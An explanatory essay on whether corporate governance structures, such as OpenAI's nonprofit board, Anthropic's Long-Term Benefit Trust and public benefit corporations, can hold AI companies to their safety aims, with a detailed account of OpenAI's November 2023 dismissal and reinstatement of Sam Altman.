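# Can Corporate Governance Hold an AI Company to Its Safety Aims?

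## Why a safety culture might fail, and what a company's structure could add

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, whom those people answer to and who can remove them. In most American companies, stockholders elect a board of directors, the board hires the chief executive, and the directors look after the stockholders' return. Several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) chose different arrangements. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business under it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to eventually choose a majority of its board. According to a 2024 essay by the law professor Roberto Tallarita, DeepMind joined Google in 2014 on condition that an ethics board would oversee its work on artificial general intelligence, meaning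 AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces the governance choices of OpenAI and Anthropic to the worry that a company pursuing only profit will act unsafely whenever doing so makes more money. The harm would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the company and so no way to charge it for the danger. Economists call such harm an externality.

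### The argument in steps

The case for unusual structures starts by assuming that founders mean what they say. Even so, their intentions bind nobody, including themselves, because a founder can change her mind, leave, or lose a vote. A safety-minded culture, meaning what the staff expect of one another and will tolerate, also has no legal force, and it changes as the staff change.

Another claim is that growth, competition and money gradually weaken good intentions, until the company has lost its safety aims without anyone having decided to give them up. This is called drift. Because no single decision marks it, the people inside the company may be the last to notice.

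The company then needs a backstop, a check that works when the intentions of those in charge fail. Founders can give legal power over the company to people who gain nothing from its profits, and who can correct its course when executives, staff and investors no longer want to. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people mission guardians. The two Harvard scholars are sceptics, and they identify three beliefs behind the decision to install guardians: that the company should serve society as well as its investors, that nobody can rely on investor-appointed directors to see to this, and that guardians answerable only to themselves can stand in for society. One can accept the first two beliefs and still reject the third, which is the subject of much of the dispute over AI companies.

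### How drift happens

Hiring is probably the slowest way for a safety culture to fail. A company of fifty can choose people who share the founders' worries, but by the time it has several thousand employees, it hires quickly and for skill, and most of its staff have arrived after the founding promises. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that even engineers who worry about AI risk and care little about money want to work where the newest systems are, so a company that slows down for safety may lose some of the people who favour slowing down.

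Departures can also weaken a safety culture. Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who quit OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", TIME reported that month. William Saunders, another former employee, told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that he had lost faith in the company's ability to make responsible decisions on its own, and that the whole industry had an incentive to deploy fast, according to TechTarget. Both were unhappy enough to leave, which limits what their testimony proves about OpenAI. But even if they were wrong about the company, the staff who remain after such departures are, on average, less worried than the staff were before.

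*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, puts the most weight on equity, the ownership stakes that young companies give people they cannot afford to pay in cash. Employees on a fixed salary want a steady employer, but those who hold equity gain from every rise in the company's value and so lean towards profitable risks. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and in February 2024 a sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital let employees turn equity into cash at the higher price. The fear of losing their jobs if a risk goes badly would normally make employees more cautious, but rivals would hire most AI developers immediately. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who want what stockholders want but, unlike stockholders, can cripple the company by walking out.

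Equity can also keep people quiet. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave up his equity so that the company's exit agreement would not bind him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never clawed anything back, but conceded that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents.

Fundraising gives outsiders the same sort of hold. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and some of the firms that own the machines are also investors. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI probably took the form of credits for its cloud service, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would stop without Microsoft's servers. Investors who pay in stages can make new demands at each stage. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that when Anthropic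 runs short of money, its board may feel bound to take a big technology company's capital on terms it dislikes. The directors need not be greedy to accept, since they may believe, correctly, that a bankrupt laboratory can't protect anyone.

Rivalry gives this reasoning some moral weight. If a competitor will release a dangerous system anyway, one company's restraint costs it money and protects few people. Anthropic openly holds part of this view. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 account of its own structure, claims that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. That may well be right, but it also means that almost any step that keeps the company near the front can pass for a step towards safety. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that time in the market with the best model is worth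 money, that time spent testing a model gives confidence that it is safe, and that the two are "at least theoretically in tension".

The wording of a promise can also weaken it. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to open-source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". Tallarita says the board decides when the phrase applies. A company can repeatedly reinterpret a promise like this, in good faith and in new circumstances, without breaking it.

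### Amoral drift in numbers

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, gave one version of this process an exact form. They called it amoral drift: market pressure pushes a company with social aims towards profit alone, even if most of its owners would rather it did not. The shareholders in their model are neither saints nor misers. Each puts some weight, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, on the damage the company does to others, but only when he feels responsible for the decision. Faced with a vote between a clean policy and a more profitable dirty one, he chooses clean if

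profit when clean > profit when dirty − λ × damage.

Put differently, his λ must exceed the extra profit divided by the damage.

Suppose a chemical company has one million shares, and ten thousand people own 100 each. Its clean process earns $80 million, or $80 a share. A dirty process would earn $120 million but do $70 million of damage to people downstream, so its net value to society would be $50 million, less than the clean one's $80 million. The dirty process earns $40 million more, so a shareholder prefers the clean one if their λ is above 40/70, or about 0.57. (Hart and Zingales use $100 of clean profit, $150 of dirty profit and $60 of damage, which requires a λ above five-sixths.) If every shareholder has a λ of 0.8, each values the dirty process at 120 − 0.8 × 70, or $64 a share, against $80 for the clean one, and they vote unanimously for the clean process.

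Now suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $90 for every share, however many people accept, and says that if he ends up with more than half, he will force out the remaining holders at $82. If an owner of 100 shares thinks the bid will fail, she can sell for $9,000 and buy her shares back afterwards at $80 each, which leaves her $1,000 ahead. If she thinks it will succeed, she gets $9,000 by selling and $8,200 by holding out. She would still refuse to sell if her own shares decided the outcome, because her portion of the damage is $7,000, which she counts as $5,600 at a weight of 0.8. But among ten thousand holders, her shares will almost never be decisive. If the chance is one in a thousand, she counts the damage as only $5.60, far less than she gains by selling, so she sells, as does everyone else.

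The bidder pays $90 million for a company that will earn $120 million, and keeps the $30 million difference. The former shareholders gain $10 million and the people downstream lose $70 million, even though every shareholder who sold would have voted the other way.

The same approach does not work in reverse. A benefactor who wanted to clean up the dirty company would have to pay its full $120 million and would then own something worth $80 million, so each public-spirited investor would rather leave the job to somebody else. This part of the model assumes that nobody takes lasting satisfaction in damage they have prevented, though some philanthropists surely do.

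Hart and Zingales also concede that Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, now makes it hard for a bidder to force out holdouts at a much lower price. The takeover defence known as a poison pill also in effect obliges a bidder to first win a vote, in which shareholders can act on their conscience. The remaining problem, in their view, is that directors and fund managers mistakenly believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. But some shareholders press companies to act in ways that may lower their market value, as Hart and Zingales describe in *The New Corporate Governance*.

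The takeover model fits AI companies only loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic did their early growing as private companies, so no hostile bidder could take them over by buying out many small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* criticizes the founders on this basis, arguing that by weakening stockholders they guarded against the lesser threat and left employees and suppliers free to put pressure on the company. Its example is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, though it acknowledges that its account of the motives is speculation. Staff may have acted from loyalty as much as from interest in their equity. The takeover model does apply to AI companies in one respect, which is the gap between what people would choose together and what each does alone. An engineer who would vote for caution can still take a better offer from a faster company, because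 her departure alone will not decide the outcome.

### What the law gives a founder to work with

A founder who wants the clean policy to outlast her has several options, and Hart and Zingales doubt most of them. She can keep voting control through special shares, as the founders of Google and Facebook did, but she will eventually lose control. She can write the policy into the company's charter, but nobody can describe every future situation. She can leave policy to a shareholder vote, the method they favour, but her policy will survive only if enough future shareholders agree with her. Or she can appoint a like-minded board and let it pick its own successors. Charitable foundations do this with fair success, but in a business it protects incompetent managers from removal, and that harm can outweigh the value of the mission.

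The AI companies' arrangements are mostly variants of the like-minded board. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act for the persons or purpose they serve, and not for themselves. In an ordinary company, directors owe it to the company and its stockholders. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, several things reinforce this duty: stockholders elect directors and can remove them, only stockholders can sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. Courts give directors wide discretion under a doctrine called the business judgment rule. A careful director with no conflict of interest may therefore spend money on safety, but nobody with power over her has much reason to insist on it.

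A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. When a nonprofit controls a profit-making company, its board may put that purpose ahead of the investors' returns, and the investors cannot vote the board out. But enforcement is weak. As a rule, only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue, and Tallarita thinks attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Still, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* pointed out that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue OpenAI's nonprofit if it failed to run the business in line with its mission.

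A trust is another way to separate power from profit. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so it has no such beneficiaries and someone else needs the right to sue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the company's board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design it as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company may enforce it, and so may groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this choice curious, and it is. Stockholders might well sue trustees whose zeal costs them money, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who let a profitable danger pass.

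### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI completed its conversion to one in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. It gives no formula for balancing them and does not rank safety above profit.

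It also makes the duty much weaker than it appears. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. A decision about the balance satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director an interested party. So a director with a large shareholding may prefer the profitable release to the cautious one, and a court should not overturn her decision if she has informed herself and the choice is not absurd.

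Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. At a company worth $80 billion, plaintiffs would need roughly $1.6 billion of stock while it is private but only $2 million once it lists, so listing would let far more investors sue. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook.

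The law requires little disclosure. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least once every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, using standards that its own board adopts. A company may bind itself to report more often, publish the report or seek outside certification, but the law requires none of these.

Israel, Anthropic's lawyer, told TIME that the public benefit form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a company can use the public as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that the statements of purpose, duties and disclosures will barely constrain it. The Harvard Law Review chapter reports that some scholars also suspect the form is nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who spend on the public good. The form still has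 the modest benefit of making it harder for stockholders to sue a board that chose safety over profit, but this only helps directors who already want to be careful.

Tallarita's objection applies beyond the PBC to any plan that relies on insulating a board from investors. Even if the insulation worked, someone would still have to make sure that the board kept to its mission. A detailed contract could forbid particular deals, such as stock options for executives, but it could not specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to fire her, and a company under many such constraints could not compete. Discretion therefore stays with the directors, whose character outsiders cannot judge. Drawing on James Madison's idea that ambition should counteract ambition, he proposes that AI companies publish what a listed company publishes and give outsiders both the legal power to enforce the safety promise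 and a strong incentive to use it. He allows that the problem may be insoluble. Anthropic's trust falls short of his test because only the company and its investors may enforce it.

### Advocates and sceptics

Anthropic's 2023 case for structure rests on the size of the externalities. The general public cannot bargain with a company as customers, workers and suppliers can, so the more harm a company can do to outsiders, the less the default rules protect them. Anthropic expected its trust to matter in extreme events rather than interfere in daily business. For example, trustees could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks before racing it to market. Anthropic also argued that checks matter more as a company matures and its effects on society grow. It called the trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

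Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded more certain in May 2024. He told TIME that the upheaval at OpenAI six months earlier had made him feel that Anthropic's approach was right, because "all these checks and balances" made such an upheaval much harder. This is an odd argument for a backstop, since the upheaval began when a board used its power to dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusted. Amodei may have meant only the chaos that followed. But Israel told investors and clients that even the directors whom the trust elects owe fiduciary duties to stockholders, and so could probably not do anything so drastic. That reassures investors, but whether it should reassure anyone else depends on whether drastic action is ever right.

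Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman as members of OpenAI's board, drew the opposite lesson from the same events. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself, but had learned that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider). They applauded sincere private efforts and granted that badly designed laws could do damage, but called on governments to regulate. They speak from the losing side of a single case, but few other people have held such powers and tried to use them, and their claim that guardians are unreliable without outside law is a measured one.

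An October 2024 article in Lawfare argued that the board's failure was a reason to better insulate the people responsible for the mission from both the profit motive and the company's hierarchy. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would combine this insulation with regulation, for instance by applying lighter rules to companies with stronger governance. They also warn that an impressive structure may lull regulators into doing less than they should.

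### Guardians are people too

The argument against relying on culture also applies to the trustees and directors who serve as the backstop. They have careers, friends and reputations of their own. Somebody chose them, and at Anthropic the company itself chose the first ones. They also depend on the staff to tell them what is going on. If the staff have come to think caution is foolish, trustees and directors will hear little and find few allies when they act. Hart and Zingales cite the Ford Foundation, where a board that chose its own successors later betrayed the founder's wishes, though they regard it as an exception.

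Fried and Reiter make this criticism most forcefully. They call guardians "agents without principals" because nobody can replace them for failing, and nobody can pay them for succeeding, since benefit to society has no agreed measure. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, but Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much and hurt both the investors and their own cause. The two scholars believe this happened with the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

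Some evidence from Europe points the other way. Charitable foundations whose boards choose their own successors own large businesses there, above all in Denmark. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, studies mostly find that these firms perform as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk, and the scarcer evidence on social conduct is mildly favourable. Fried and Reiter would discount the comparison because the mission and the investors' interests largely coincide at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker that a foundation controls, whereas an AI company's mission might one day mean giving up its most profitable product. The European record shows that boards which answer to nobody can run a business sensibly, but it provides little evidence of what they do when the mission becomes very expensive.

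So structure depends only partly on culture. A trustee with no shares lacks one strong reason to ignore problems, and directors need less courage if investors cannot remove them. How much this helps at a particular company depends on three questions.

To learn of problems, the overseers need a right to information and employees who can speak to them without risking their equity. Nobody announces that a company is drifting from its safety aims, and a report every two years against the board's own standards would reveal little of that drift.

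The people responsible for holding a company to its safety aims can act only if they have a legal power that suits the problem and the independence to use it. The power to choose directors, for example, is poorly suited to stopping the release of one model.

Others may be able to undo what the guardians decide. Stockholders may hold a termination power, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", that lets them end the arrangement without the guardians' consent. Staff and suppliers may be able to reverse a decision by threatening to leave, even if they have no formal power. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later.

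## OpenAI in November 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's directors owed investors nothing, and on paper they had about as much power as founders can give such a board. In 2019 the nonprofit needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Any excess would go to the nonprofit.

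The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose main legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles. Everyone who invested or received equity signed papers stating prominently at the top that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own part of the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI was even prepared to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race that left too little room for safety, though its investors might get nothing.

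Altman described these safeguards to the US Senate in May 2023 as a way to keep OpenAI to its mission. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes his assurances that the independent directors held no equity and that the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence. Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat on the board. According to TIME, Microsoft was entitled to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment.

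After a run of departures, the board had six directors by November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, explained that a majority could remove a director and that the board answered only to itself. The independent directors made up only half the board, so they needed the help of one of Altman's colleagues to remove him. On 16 November all three and Sutskever signed his dismissal, as Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Altman and Brockman took no part.

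### What reached the directors

Much of what outsiders know about the board's reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The court dismissed his claims in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the trial produced sworn accounts of Altman's firing from most of the people involved. Few of these witnesses were neutral. The former directors were defending their own decision, and Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion.

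Toner learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. She first made this public in a 2024 interview (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She later testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge). She took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis at the trial, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

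TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* names the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another of the board's red flags. Field also reports an allegation that Altman was not open about owning OpenAI's startup fund. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley told the court that the board's structure allowed it to resist investors, but that it depended on executives for information and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

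The complaints became a case for dismissal when two senior executives confided in the board. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then talked to the independent directors, who asked for supporting screenshots. Most or all of these came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He assembled them into a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

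OpenAI's lawyer later exposed weaknesses in the memo's evidence. Sutskever had written that Altman was pushed out of an earlier job at the startup investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it. The memo also accused Altman of lying about whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and did not know whether the review had taken place. The memo named several people whom the directors might want to question, but as far as Sutskever knew, no director, himself included, discussed doing so. He said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

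Murati had first-hand knowledge, and she supported part of the memo under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the company's deployment safety board. So the allegation was better founded than Sutskever's methods suggest. But in November 2023 the directors had only Murati's private statements and screenshots, and she had not agreed to defend them in public.

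Toner's own position was also insecure. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her removal with Altman, and at one point supported it. A few weeks later he and Toner voted together to remove Altman. Nobody has shown that she acted to save her seat, and her complaints about the flow of information were much older, but the directors were themselves involved in the dispute among executives.

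### From Friday to Wednesday

OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. The directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered them in their duties, and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, Brockman was removed as chairman but was to stay on as president, and OpenAI (2023) predicted a "seamless transition". Brockman resigned that day. Three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

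Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that by Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and press reports said the board wanted him back. At some point after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that its destruction could not be consistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them.

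That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled being very unhappy with the idea, while the other directors were more open to it, Toner most of all. He said the idea was soon dropped because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner disputes this account. Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she arranged the call or that the other directors favoured a merger. OpenAI's 2019 structure had already provided for a merger of this kind, though as a way to avoid a race.

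On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Search Engine Journal reported that a former chief executive of GitHub had turned the job down. The directors issued another statement defending the dismissal. They wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their supervision of the company, but again gave no examples. Murati, whose evidence had helped to convince them, refused to sign it. She spent the night texting Altman. He asked whether things were going well or badly, and offered to walk away if that would help. She told him it was "very bad", that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, and that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision.

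On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless both men returned and the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, and that the board lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They also rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast for safety. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, Fried and Reiter 700 out of 770, and Field more than 750. The counts probably differ because people kept signing. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had helped bring about the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

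Even Shear, the board's new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed in principle, and Altman was back by Wednesday. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair of a new board, with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers as a member. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board, and a committee of directors was to oversee an independent review of the events. OpenAI later added that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. The old board won some concessions, since the staff had demanded that every director resign, but it failed to keep Altman from running the company.

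### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They accepted that the board's public statement gave its true reasons and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

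That phrase is weaker than it may seem. Hardly anything obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, but it may do so for reasons much less serious than dishonesty. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that choosing and judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important tasks. WilmerHale's conclusion is consistent with some directors reasonably wanting Altman out and others reasonably wanting him back. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

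OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot tell how WilmerHale judged each accusation in Sutskever's memo. Zilis told the court that the lack of public disclosure worried her more than anything else in the affair. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back, although Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

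When OpenAI released the summary, it announced that Altman would return to the board and three new directors would join. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline addressed a weakness, since the old board had learned of the most serious complaints only because two executives chose to talk.

### Candour, safety, and Altman's answer

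Nothing the directors have said since supports the assumption, common at the time, that they dismissed Altman over a dangerous discovery. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). In an earlier statement quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer group, she said the decision concerned the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company". Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related".

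Still, several of the alleged lapses in candour were about safety procedures. If a chief executive misstates whether a model needs a safety review, the directors can no longer tell which models are safe, even if that model turns out harmless. Schizer argued that a board could not accept such conduct, assuming the facts were as Musk's lawyer presented them. McCauley said the directors had worried about their oversight when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The directors seem to have acted over candour because they thought they would later need it to oversee safety. This made their case hard to explain to employees who could see no present danger.

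Altman denies the charge. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", criticised the board's handling of his removal, and blamed misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyer named four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. He described the events of 2023 as an "incredible betrayal".

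Altman denied the accusation, and some of the evidence supports him. The memo's main example of lying in one episode was that he had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A chief executive who dislikes conflict might do this without meaning to deceive anyone, and TechCrunch reports that Sutskever and Murati had complained about his dislike of conflict. Murati testified that he told people what they wanted to hear. The two colleagues who knew the evidence best signed the letter demanding his return, as did almost everyone else who worked for him.

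But giving people conflicting assurances is serious when one of them is a director. Murati also testified that Altman had made a specific false statement about a safety procedure, and said that the problems with him continued after he came back. The trial did not settle whether he had deceived the board. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

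### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors' legal powers worked. The dismissal took effect immediately, and no investor could vote them out. If the structure failed, it was because it did not address employees' financial interests. The 2019 rules kept directors with a financial stake out of conflicted votes, but OpenAI had recruited staff with "startup-like equity", so several hundred people who would have to live with the board's decision also had a financial stake in it. Public Citizen drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that if a nonprofit's directors lose their seats for trying to supervise its company, the nonprofit seems to be subordinate to the company.

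Many insiders put more of the blame on the directors. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Murati testified that the process was too opaque for anyone to trust. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

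The board acted quickly and secretly because a hearing would have given Altman time to organise, and the speed with which he and his allies did organise suggests that the fear was justified. The directors' silence after the dismissal is harder to defend, since they no longer had a surprise to protect. Perhaps they could not explain the decision without exposing Murati and Sutskever. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." If Toner is right, the directors should have found out before they dismissed Altman whether Murati, their chosen successor, would defend them.

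A better case for the dismissal might not have been enough, because the threat to the company could sway even someone who still believed the charges against Altman. The employees complained about process in their letter, and some of them might have accepted the decision if the board had explained it. But Sutskever already knew the reasons, and he gave way too. He testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and he did not cite any new evidence in Altman's favour.

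That threat was unusually strong because Microsoft had made it easy to carry out. Employees who quit in protest normally have to look for work one at a time, and they lose their colleagues and projects. Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power, had offered all of OpenAI's staff jobs under the same leaders. Salesforce, another software company, was also making offers to OpenAI's researchers. The board legally controlled the company, but it could not make anyone work there.

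The threat also gave the directors a dilemma that had little to do with profit. If they held out and the staff left, OpenAI's work would continue inside Microsoft, a company with no nonprofit above it. Someone who cared only about the mission might well prefer Altman at OpenAI, under a new board and facing a review. Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and only wanted to keep his hands off artificial general intelligence. The directors still settled the next day. Nobody can know how many people would have left, because the settlement came first. Altman later told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

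Money probably strengthened the employees' threat. They were three months away from being able to sell some of their equity to Thrive Capital, and the company's collapse would have made their shares nearly worthless. But the amount at stake does not show why each person signed. Sutskever, who had one of the larger holdings, testified that he was not concerned about losing it. Others may have trusted Altman, disliked how the board had treated him, or not wanted to be the only person in the office who had not signed.

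Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. Nadella denied demanding his reinstatement and told the court that he had tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its people if necessary. Musk's lawyer said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and in choosing the new board. Murati wrote most of the messages between her and Nadella, which is at least as consistent with OpenAI's executives asking Microsoft for help as with Microsoft giving them orders. Zilis remembered Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Microsoft did not need to demand anything once its job offer was public, because OpenAI's employees could then make the demands themselves.

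One can also see the episode as a check that partly worked. The directors learned of a problem that the chief executive had good reason to hide from them, and they acted on it even though he was one of the most admired people in their industry. Altman stayed off the board for almost four months and had to submit to an outside review. The directors achieved this with no shares, no staff of their own and only a few allies. Fried and Reiter judge them much more harshly, arguing that they nearly wiped out the investors and may have left OpenAI less safe than before.

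The evidence most strongly suggests that the board gave way because the staff could leave. The board's mistakes weakened its position, and with a documented case and Murati's firm support it might have held out longer or won better terms. But preparation would not have removed the employees' equity or Microsoft's offer, and any OpenAI board that tried to dismiss a popular chief executive would have faced both. Three of the four people who signed the dismissal lost their seats within a week, which any director considering a similar dismissal will remember.

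### The safety staff afterwards

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, around the same time as Jan Leike, who complained about "shiny products" and called for a change of culture. Altman replied that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it, TIME reported. OpenAI also closed two groups that worked on long-term risks: the superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI under human control, and the AGI Readiness team, where Rosie Campbell worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Campbell testified that OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team and that its members could look for other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her continue her work, and left.

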